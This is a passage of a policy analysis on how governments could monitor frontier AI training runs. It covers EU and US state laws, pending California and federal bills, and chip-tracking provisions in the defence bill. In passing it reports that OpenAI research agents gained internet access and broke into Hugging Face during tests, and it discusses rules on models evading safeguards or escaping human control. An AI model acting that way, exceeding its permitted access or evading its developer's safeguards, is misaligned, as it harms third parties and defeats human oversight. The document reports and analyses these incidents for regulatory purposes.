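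On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company.

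The investigations may test whether the act covers internal models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Legal experts have questioned whether the act covers the break-ins, because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

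The Commission's argument looks stronger for models that a company also sells. It treats the development of those models as one possible source of the risks that a developer must assess, so a dangerous test could be evidence of a poor assessment. The argument is harder to make about the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI never meant to release it. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a company can place a model on the market by using it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A research model that helps to build the next commercial model might therefore count as being on the market, though this would stretch the wording. If the courts reject both arguments, developers will be free to keep their most capable models out of the notification system for as long as they use them only for research.

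The guidelines leave another gap for companies that refine someone else's model. Such a company takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore exceed the act's compute threshold for a new model while refining Llama 3 and still have no duty to notify anyone.

### California's SB 53

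Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing its predecessor. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the compute used for later refinement. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Smaller developers above the compute threshold only have to publish a short report on each model they release. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law requires a developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks but sets no particular standards for managing them.

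Every three months, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, not released to the public, of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It can propose another reasonable schedule, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). This is the closest American law comes to covering the internal models discussed earlier, but the state learns nothing directly from these summaries about the size, start or progress of a training run.

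Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the types of incident, which include a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. In the OpenAI case, whether the company had to report its agents' internet access in late May depended on how this definition was read. If OpenAI had classed it as a critical incident, the state would have known by mid-June, about a month before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. But OpenAI could have argued that it didn't qualify, because nobody had been hurt and the behaviour didn't yet point to a catastrophe.

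The state attorney general enforces the law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. At $5 per chip-hour, $1 million would pay for about twelve hours on the 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3. Bad publicity and lawsuits probably worry a large developer more than the fine. Violations are also hard to detect, because each developer calculates for itself whether it has crossed 10^26 FLOP, and the law doesn't require it to report how much compute it used. An attorney general who suspected a company of staying quiet about crossing the threshold would have to start with outside estimates, which can easily be wrong by a factor of three or ten.

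Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describe SB 53 as a bargain. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies get the power to verify what companies claim. For now, there is much more trust than verification. The report, published in November, treats California as still at the beginning of implementation. The state has to settle which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also needs more organisations that can evaluate models, and a plan for AI that automates its own development. (One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and others have moved to Anthropic and elsewhere.)

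Some conservative and libertarian think tanks partly support this kind of law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of the law's limited scope but worries that the quarterly summaries could become a formality, since companies have to file them even when nothing has changed. That worry seems fair, because a summary is useful only if someone at the state reads it and knows enough to ask a follow-up question. In 2027, the Office of Emergency Services has to start publishing anonymised annual reports on the incidents it hears about, which should give the public a first impression of how the law is working.

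### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a tougher bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the New York and California laws are now largely identical in scope.

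The two laws still differ in how quickly a developer must report a safety incident, with a limit of 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York is also setting up an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises banks and insurers. This may be the more important difference, because the department has long experience of examining unwilling companies. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, think the convergence matters more than the differences. For developers, they are probably right, since one set of safety documents should satisfy most of both laws. But because the laws are aligned, New York will learn no more than California does about how much compute a run used.

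Illinois went further in July 2026, despite President Trump's warning to states not to regulate AI (Levy, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act uses the same 10^26 threshold but also requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). No other American law requires this for frontier AI. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

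These audits don't amount to serious implementation, because auditors check whether a developer has met the law's requirements for its safety framework and don't have to look at compute figures. Some audits might still involve compute. If a company promised in its framework to run new safety tests whenever training compute had grown fourfold, an auditor would have to find out how much compute it had used. A company could avoid this by leaving compute out of its framework. A small amendment could extend the audits to training compute. Auditors will already be visiting the companies, so checking chip-hours would add only modest work.

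### Asia

China appears to impose no duties based on training compute. Its main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the Chinese public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The rules expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public. Chinese officials may still know a good deal about large training runs through state-owned cloud companies, subsidies and planning permission for data centres. Foreign governments and the Chinese public can't count on getting that information.

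Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced systems have safety duties if training took at least 10^26 FLOP. The government has said it will wait at least a year before imposing fines, so for now this rule also amounts to self-reporting.

### How one training run would look to the authorities

Suppose a large California developer starts a 90-day training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2027, on about 96,000 H100s, for a model it plans to sell worldwide. The developer knew the size of the run when it reserved the chips, so it should already have notified the European Commission. The run passes the EU's threshold on day 3 and the American states' threshold on day 30.

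No law in California, New York or Illinois requires the developer to send the state a compute figure on either date. California's next quarterly summary might mention the model if the developer's staff had started using an early version, but otherwise it probably wouldn't. When the developer releases the model, it publishes a report on the model's uses and risks. In 2028, at least seven months after the run ends, an auditor working under the Illinois law checks whether the developer has followed its safety framework.

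During the run, organisations such as METR, which work inside companies by invitation, would be the outsiders most likely to see anything useful. If the developer had failed to notify the Commission, officials would probably first learn of the model from its release or from an employee using the AI Office's whistleblower channel.

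## Would the US measures of late 2026 put training runs under supervision?

California's SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would come closest to putting training runs under supervision. It would require the largest developers to account for their computing every month and have an outsider check the figures. Another California bill and a federal draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place evaluators inside the companies, where they could see much of what happens during training. Two other federal bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, mainly control releases. All of these are still proposals. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but the legal basis for that deadline is unclear.

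### Monthly compute reports in California

The official sponsors of SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the bill's main duty would be for developers to publish a monthly, independently verified breakdown of their computing into risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. The bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). California's existing law, SB 53, doesn't require developers to report compute figures.

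Suppose a developer can use 500,000 H100s, which provide 360 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It reports that 50% went to customers, 40% to research and development and 10% to risk mitigation. The research and development share is 144 million chip-hours, or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP at the speed per chip Meta achieved when training Llama 3. If the report is accurate, no training run in that category can have used more than that during the month.

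The published breakdown wouldn't show whether the developer had spent those chip-hours on one large run or on thousands of experiments. But a verifier could hardly confirm the 40% without seeing logs that list the biggest jobs. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP spread over 90 days would use 69 million chip-hours a month, nearly half of the research total, and would be hard to overlook. If California passed SB 27 and enforced it, that would therefore probably count as serious implementation, even though the reports cover a company's computing budget rather than individual runs.

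The verifier would have more trouble checking how a developer categorized its compute than how much it used in total. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and a better product, so a developer could reasonably count that work as risk mitigation or as product development. The bill would let the state require a minimum share for risk mitigation, which would give developers a reason to count as much work as they could under that category. The verifier would also have to make sure that companies counted their internal research agents as research, not as ordinary use of finished models.

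Three categories are also too few to show some important changes. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, most of the freed computing went to other models. Work on Astra and work on those models probably both count as research and development, so the monthly report would probably have looked almost the same. Readers of the published report could not see the shift, though a verifier with access to the underlying records could.

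### Limits on research computing

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's disaster response, would enforce the bill's more drastic parts. It could limit the compute a company devotes to frontier research, require a minimum share for risk mitigation, and delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act to cap frontier AI compute*.

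Accounts of the bill differ on how the caps would start. According to Newsweek, the bill lets Cal OES impose caps. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on the California bills, the bill itself sets proportional limits, which the government would then adjust over time. A cap written into the law would apply from the first day, whereas Cal OES might take months to justify one.

A proportional cap limits a share of the company's compute and not the amount. If the developer with 500,000 H100s faced a cap of 40%, it could use 200,000 of them for research. If it bought another 250,000 chips for its customers, it could move 100,000 chips' worth of computing into research without breaking the rule. Focal News reports that Cal OES would adjust the caps quarterly, which could make up for this. With a company's total compute growing by a factor of g each year, the share that keeps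 research compute constant after t years is:

new share = original share ÷ g^t

If total compute doubles every year, Cal OES would have to lower the cap by about 16% each quarter to keep the amount of compute it permits constant, from 40% to 34%, then 28%, 24% and 20% by the end of the year. Research would still advance through better methods, so a compute cap alone would slow a developer but not stop its progress. This may be why the bill, as Mowshowitz reads it, also leaves room for limits on the speed of capability gains and even absolute limits on them.

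The power to delay internal use works differently. If each model helps build the next, the pace of development depends partly on how soon the company can use a new model. Suppose a company produces a new generation every four months and each depends entirely on the one before. A two-month wait would stretch the cycle to six months and cut output from three generations a year to two. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. But an inspector could check this rule without measuring compute precisely, since the company's access records show which models its researchers used and when.

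### Embedded evaluators and a moratorium

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on the same day. It would strengthen SB 53 and lower its compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the EU's figure. Developers would have to assess severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally and before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the large developers, and Cal OES could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release.

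A power to suspend training is a binding limit, much stronger than anything now in American law, but it would work only if someone noticed a problem in time. An embedded evaluator who read agents' records might have spotted the early signs of the Hugging Face attack, but a monthly compute report would not have shown them. AB 1 would therefore help more than SB 27 with incidents like that one, while SB 27 would be more useful for checking whether a company had slowed down.

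A third bill, SB 11, would go further than either. Mowshowitz describes it as an outright moratorium, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package it belongs to would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and ensure that companies had emergency shutdown plans. The effect would depend largely on how "self-improving" is defined. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on agents, so a ban on any AI help with AI research would immediately disrupt ordinary work, but a ban on fully automated research would change much less for now because the agents still need human help with many longer tasks.

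Compute totals wouldn't help the state enforce either version. An inspector would have to find out who wrote the code, who chose the experiments and how much the human researchers had reviewed.

These bills were part of a batch of more than a dozen on AI, including one that would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

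### The SAFE AI Act

The Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy are sponsoring the federal SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In the outline, they promised safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

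The draft went further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties, a description that closely fits the Hugging Face break-in.

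Tests before internal deployment would cover models like the one mainly responsible for that break-in, which OpenAI never meant to sell. But these tests come at the end of training, or at least after the developer has a version worth using. The tests would also carry their own danger, so someone would still have to make sure that the evaluators' systems were properly isolated.

Supervision of training would come mainly from another clause. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its frontier models improve, or on the inputs it uses to develop them. It could also require specified levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

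Compute is the most obvious input to limit. For example, CAISI might allow a company's largest training run to double each year. After two years the company could train with four times its original compute, instead of 25 times at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year. To enforce this limit, CAISI would need to know how much compute each run used, so it would need reports that it could check. A limit on capabilities would be much harder to enforce. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR thought that progress there might have sped up by as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3. A company accused of exceeding a legal limit on the pace of progress could exploit a margin of error that wide.

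The clause permits CAISI to impose bounds but does not impose any itself. An administration that disliked the idea could leave the clause unused without repealing it.

### Licences and verifiers

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Like the SAFE AI Act, both would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they would leave the testing to independent verification organisations instead of government staff.

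A licence for release is binding, but it applies after training is over. Under the MONITOR Act, a company could presumably finish a run of any size and use the model for its own research before applying for approval. The application might include the compute total, which a verifier could compare with the logs. That would be a form of audited reporting, though it would miss models that never reached the market. The FRONTIER Act's value for monitoring would depend even more on what the verifiers had to examine. Neither bill appears to require reports during a run.

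Independent verifiers can hire specialists at salaries that a government department would struggle to match, and a change of president doesn't replace their staff. But they may hesitate to criticise developers who choose and pay them. California's AB 1 avoids part of this problem by having the state assign the evaluators.

### The White House's deadline

The White House unveiled its Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, in early October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as reported in Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). By early December it had set a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. A company can meet that deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, before anyone has checked any figures. It is also unclear whether the auditors must examine training compute and who will see their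 findings.

A White House task force can't create legal duties for private companies without a statute or contract to rely on. The government could use the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to demand compute reports, although ordering a company to hire an auditor would go further than asking it for information. It could also make audits a condition of government contracts. The government may also be relying on informal pressure. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that developers already feel they need official approval to release their best models.

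Informal pressure can work quickly, and most developers may well meet the deadline. But if a company refused, the government could probably punish it only through some other power, and the White House could drop the demand as easily as President Trump dropped Biden's reporting order. Without a law to enforce it, the deadline doesn't amount to serious implementation, however thorough the audits turn out to be.

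The table compares the seven measures. Its California dates assume that the legislature passes the bills in 2027 and that they take effect the following January, as new laws usually do. An urgency bill can take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote.

| Measure | Strength of rule | Trigger | Checker | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 27 (California) | Audited reporting of compute, with binding limits | Monthly, for the largest developers | Independent verifiers, with Cal OES adjusting limits | January 2028 |
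| AB 1 (California) | Inspection from inside, with power to suspend training | 10^25 FLOP | State-assigned evaluators | January 2028 |
| SB 11 (California) | Binding limit | Work on self-improving AI | Unclear | January 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act | Inspection from inside, with binding limits if CAISI sets them | Internal or external deployment, or an emergency | Government evaluators | Halt orders soon after passage, most duties 18 months later |
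| MONITOR Act | Binding limit on release | Planned release | Independent verification organisations | After passage, so probably 2027 or later |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation, with power to block dangerous models | Development of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | After passage, so probably 2027 or later |
| SI Force deadline | Outside safety audits of unclear scope | Being a frontier developer | Auditors hired by the developer | 31 December 2026 |

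### Objections from industry

The industry has no common position on pacing. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, said that in 2027 governments would have to define a safe frontier for AI development in law. A Microsoft white paper recommends legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research. Some laboratory employees, including Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, welcomed the California bills, but their support doesn't commit their employers.

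In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates reacted angrily and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

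Developers also have an understandable reason to want a single national rule. If the California bills and a federal bill both became law, one company might face two sets of embedded evaluators and two definitions of research compute. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. It would also require independent audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. If Congress passed the draft as written, it could block much of what SB 27 and AB 1 would do. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, like the SAFE and MONITOR bills, would leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards.

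That addresses the concerns of states that want to go further, but it doesn't prevent duplication. The regulators could reduce it by accepting one another's audits. California faces a harder problem because OpenAI trained Astra largely in Texas. It can regulate companies that do business in California, but a developer might challenge a law that limited how it used chips elsewhere.

Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about its proportional caps. Such caps would let a company's research grow with its customer base, and they would favour companies with many customers over a new laboratory that spends almost everything on research. Mowshowitz expects critics to call the bills regulatory capture, in which rules protect established companies. He replies that only frontier developers would face meaningful restrictions, so the bills would put OpenAI,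 Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. His reply is convincing for small companies but less so for a newcomer trying to join the top five.

The other competitive worry is China. Open models, the best of which are Chinese, trail the leading American models by eight to ten months on private tests. A limit that delayed the leading American developers by a year could erase their lead, unless it also slowed the developers behind them, who would have weaker models to distil. Becker argues that the United States won't win the race by building a system that people can neither understand nor control. That is a good reason to accept some delay, but how much depends on whether China would accept comparable limits.

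A common limit could make caution less of a competitive disadvantage for the companies that SB 27 covers. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in favour of the bill, said developers were neglecting basic safety practices because they feared falling behind. A rule that slows the leading five companies together mostly preserves their order, so each loses less ground to its rivals than if it slowed down alone.

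### Is 18 months too long?

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is that it would take effect too late. Even if Congress had passed it on 3 January 2027, the first day of the new session, most of its duties would not have begun until July 2028. If the compute used to train the largest models kept growing fivefold a year, it would rise about elevenfold in those 18 months, from roughly 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he is very uncertain. If he is right, the evaluators would start work after the period that worries him most.

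The bill's main answer to this objection is its emergency halt orders, which would be available almost immediately. But the Secretary of Commerce would have to know about a danger before ordering a company to stop. During the first 18 months there might be no embedded evaluators to warn the government, so it would depend on the developer, a whistleblower or a victim to report the danger.

Beyer says Congress has to act swiftly but also get the law right, so the sponsors published an outline and asked for comments before finishing the text. Mowshowitz writes that a year ago he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively, but that he endorses it now because the situation has become so urgent. In the meantime, Bonta has sued OpenAI under existing California laws, alleging that it failed to properly secure and monitor its models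 during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Reporting can start before limits do. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, and developers know which of their projects used them. Legislators could require a first compute report within a few months of a law's passage and give the regulator longer to train evaluators and decide on limits. The early reports would contain errors and disputed labels, but they would give the regulator a baseline for later figures and help it choose which companies to inspect first.

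## What moves compute rules from proposal to enforcement?

The California and federal bills still have to survive lobbying, amendments and officials who may not want to use their new powers. Another measure, which would make companies account for AI chips after they leave the United States, has got further. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, proposed it in May 2025, and congressional negotiators included it in the final text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December 2026. By 9 December neither chamber had voted on that text, and President Trump would still have to sign it. The measure deals with where chips are, not with training runs, but its history shows how a compute rule can advance through Congress and how much it can change in the process.

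### How chip tracking got into the defence bill

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Cotton introduced it, gave the Department of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. A House version followed a week later, and FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists cosponsors from both parties. In July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to one year, and an amendment filed in late August kept the longer period (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

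A related proposal, the GAIN AI Act, got further before it failed. The measure, from the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. In October 2025, the Senate voted 77–20 for its version of that year's defence bill, which contained the Act, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Senators were voting on the whole bill, so the margin is weak evidence of support for the chip measure. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign to remove the measure, with the White House's backing, and that it was dropped.

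The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this account from MIT Technology Review.

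Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On its own, a supporter's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence. But Nvidia had announced its Fleet Intelligence tool in December 2025, three months before the trade group objected. Some of the objection may still be valid, since tracking chips is much easier when the owner cooperates than when the owner is trying to fake the chips' location.

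By July 2026, the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills were due to be added to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Tech* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure inside one is much more likely to become law than a bill on its own. This year's defence bill was less certain to pass than usual. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version because they opposed the war in Iran, and that the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212. House Republicans also planned to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. These disputes were unrelated to chips but could have stopped the chip measures from passing.

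Chip smuggling became a much bigger political issue in the autumn because of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's products. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle those products into China, and a federal indictment alleges that it helped divert AI technology. The company denies wrongdoing. US officials have also accused a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

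In mid-November, Commerce issued an interim final rule to close a loophole in its AI chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the controversy around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. An agency can normally put an interim final rule into effect before considering public comments, so Commerce could act within weeks under existing law. However, a later administration can withdraw such a rule more easily than it can repeal a statute.

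At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three chip bills needed, and he gave it shortly before the hearing began. According to The Business Times, the criticism of Huang won over lawmakers. Given this timing, the scrutiny in the preceding weeks probably mattered more than anything Huang said that day.

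Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text in the names of its Republican chairman and its senior Democrat. On the same day, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed new indictments for chip smuggling (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

### What the defence bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains three chip measures, which apply at different points in the supply chain. The AI OVERWATCH Act covers sales of chips, the MATCH Act covers the machines that make them, and the Chip Security Act covers chips after export.

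Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, Commerce would have to refuse every licence to export chips above a set performance level to companies from China and other countries of concern. Commerce could not change that level for 18 months, which would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least that long. Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) also describes a volume limit for weaker chips that still need a licence, under which shipments of such a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number that American customers receive. Commerce would have to show Congress each application and draft licence at least 15 days before approving it.

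The MATCH Act would give the Commerce Department 150 days to write rules on chipmaking equipment, including some of ASML's lithography machines. If allied governments did not adopt similar controls, the United States would extend its own to their companies' equipment. Negotiators softened this part. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the final version was weaker than the original but would still ban exports to China of several critical tools (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The new controls would probably not apply to Samsung and SK Hynix's existing factories in China. The Dutch government has called it unacceptable for the United States to extend its rules beyond its borders in this way.

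The Chip Security Act would require a way of checking whether exported data-centre AI chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a detailed version from June, would let the Commerce Department accept periodic inspections, statements from trusted companies that all their chips are accounted for, or signals that verify a chip's location. The department could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. This is looser than what Senator Elizabeth Warren described in the debate over the bill, when she said that any exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

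How strict the rule was would depend on which of these methods Commerce chose. A company's own statement is close to self-reporting, though the June version allowed this only for American companies that keep secure control of their chips and others that Commerce considers reliable. An independent inspection is closer to an audit, and a signed and timed signal provides technical evidence.

The table compares the June version with Cotton's original bill.

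| Provision | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | Some way of checking for diversion within a year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for licensed exporters | Commerce may require them |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce considers appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
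| Study of ways to check what chips are computing | Required | Not listed |

If the final act keeps the June timetable and Trump signs it on 31 December 2026, Commerce will have to report to Congress on its plans by late July 2027 and propose regulations by late September. The first requirement would apply by the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030, if ever. Commerce could waive the requirements after notifying Congress if it found, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

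### Location is not computation

A chip that responds to a location check from a data centre in Malaysia could be training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or sitting idle, and the tracking record would look the same in each case. The Chip Security Act therefore would not enable an authority to detect that a training run had started, measure its size or identify who was conducting it.

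Cotton's original bill would have taken a small step in that direction by requiring Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which are ways of checking what kind of job a chip is doing. The June amendment left these methods out of its list of studies, though Commerce could still look into them under a general clause about preventing unauthorised use.

The June version also did not direct Commerce to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. It would therefore not cover most of the chips that trained GPT-6 Astra's generation of models, including those at OpenAI's site in Texas. It would not cover most chips already abroad either, because the duty starts when someone exports a chip or transfers it again. Commerce would not have to require physical changes to chips or a "kill switch" that could turn them off remotely.

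The AI OVERWATCH Act comes slightly closer to monitoring computation. Companies from China and other countries of concern would need a licence to use advanced chips remotely in other countries once their use passed a certain scale. To apply that rule, cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities and add up their use, which could give Commerce useful information. But the bill would restrict access to chips without requiring customers to declare individual training runs, and American developers would not need a licence.

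Tracking could still help with monitoring later by showing where the large clusters are. Both the original bill and the June version allowed Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this record should be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty. Making it compulsory would be an inexpensive improvement. Foster wants to go further with a bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and a check of that licence before a chip could connect. This would give the government power over how people use chips as well as where they keep them.

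### Slow deadlines and predictable inspections

Rehman, who admits to having no legal training, argues mainly that the version the House committee passed in March has deadlines that are too long and inspections that could be predictable. Both criticisms are fair, although the first needs some qualification.

At the estimated smuggling rate of 2024 and 2025, another 225,000 advanced chips would reach China in the year before the first requirement takes effect. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadline. The trade group's public objection can't explain the change, because the one-year deadline appeared in a draft eight months before the objection. Private lobbying might explain it, but so might the work of preparing the rule. Commerce has to consult companies, publish a proposal and read the comments, and a badly prepared rule is easier to challenge in court.

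The deadlines are maximums, as Rehman points out, so Commerce could move sooner. Nvidia's tool already exists, so a basic requirement for newer chips looks possible within months. The longer schedule makes more sense for older chips and for methods that can withstand deliberate tampering.

Inspections are one of the methods Commerce could accept, but the text describes them only as "periodic". Rehman worries that an owner who knew the date of a visit could prepare for it, and wants random or very short-notice inspections like those for nuclear sites. The problem is slightly different with chips, because someone who has diverted them has to bring them back or find convincing substitutes before the inspectors arrive, while a nuclear cheat has to remove something incriminating. If inspectors check serial numbers, a buyer who has permanently sold chips to China will have trouble passing even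 an announced visit, but an owner who has lent them out for three months could pass easily.

Suppose that inspectors make an average of r visits a year at random times, and that the chips are missing for m months. The chance that at least one visit falls within that period is

1 − e^(−r × m ÷ 12)

With four random visits a year, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching an owner whose chips were missing for three months and an 86% chance if they were missing for six. If the four visits were on fixed dates, an owner who returned the chips before each one would never be caught. Commerce could fix this weakness in its regulations without another act of Congress.

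### Nuclear inspection after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had a similar weakness before 1991. Its routine inspections confirmed that declared nuclear material was still where it should be. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, Iraqi scientists did secret work elsewhere on the site while inspectors visited the declared facilities.

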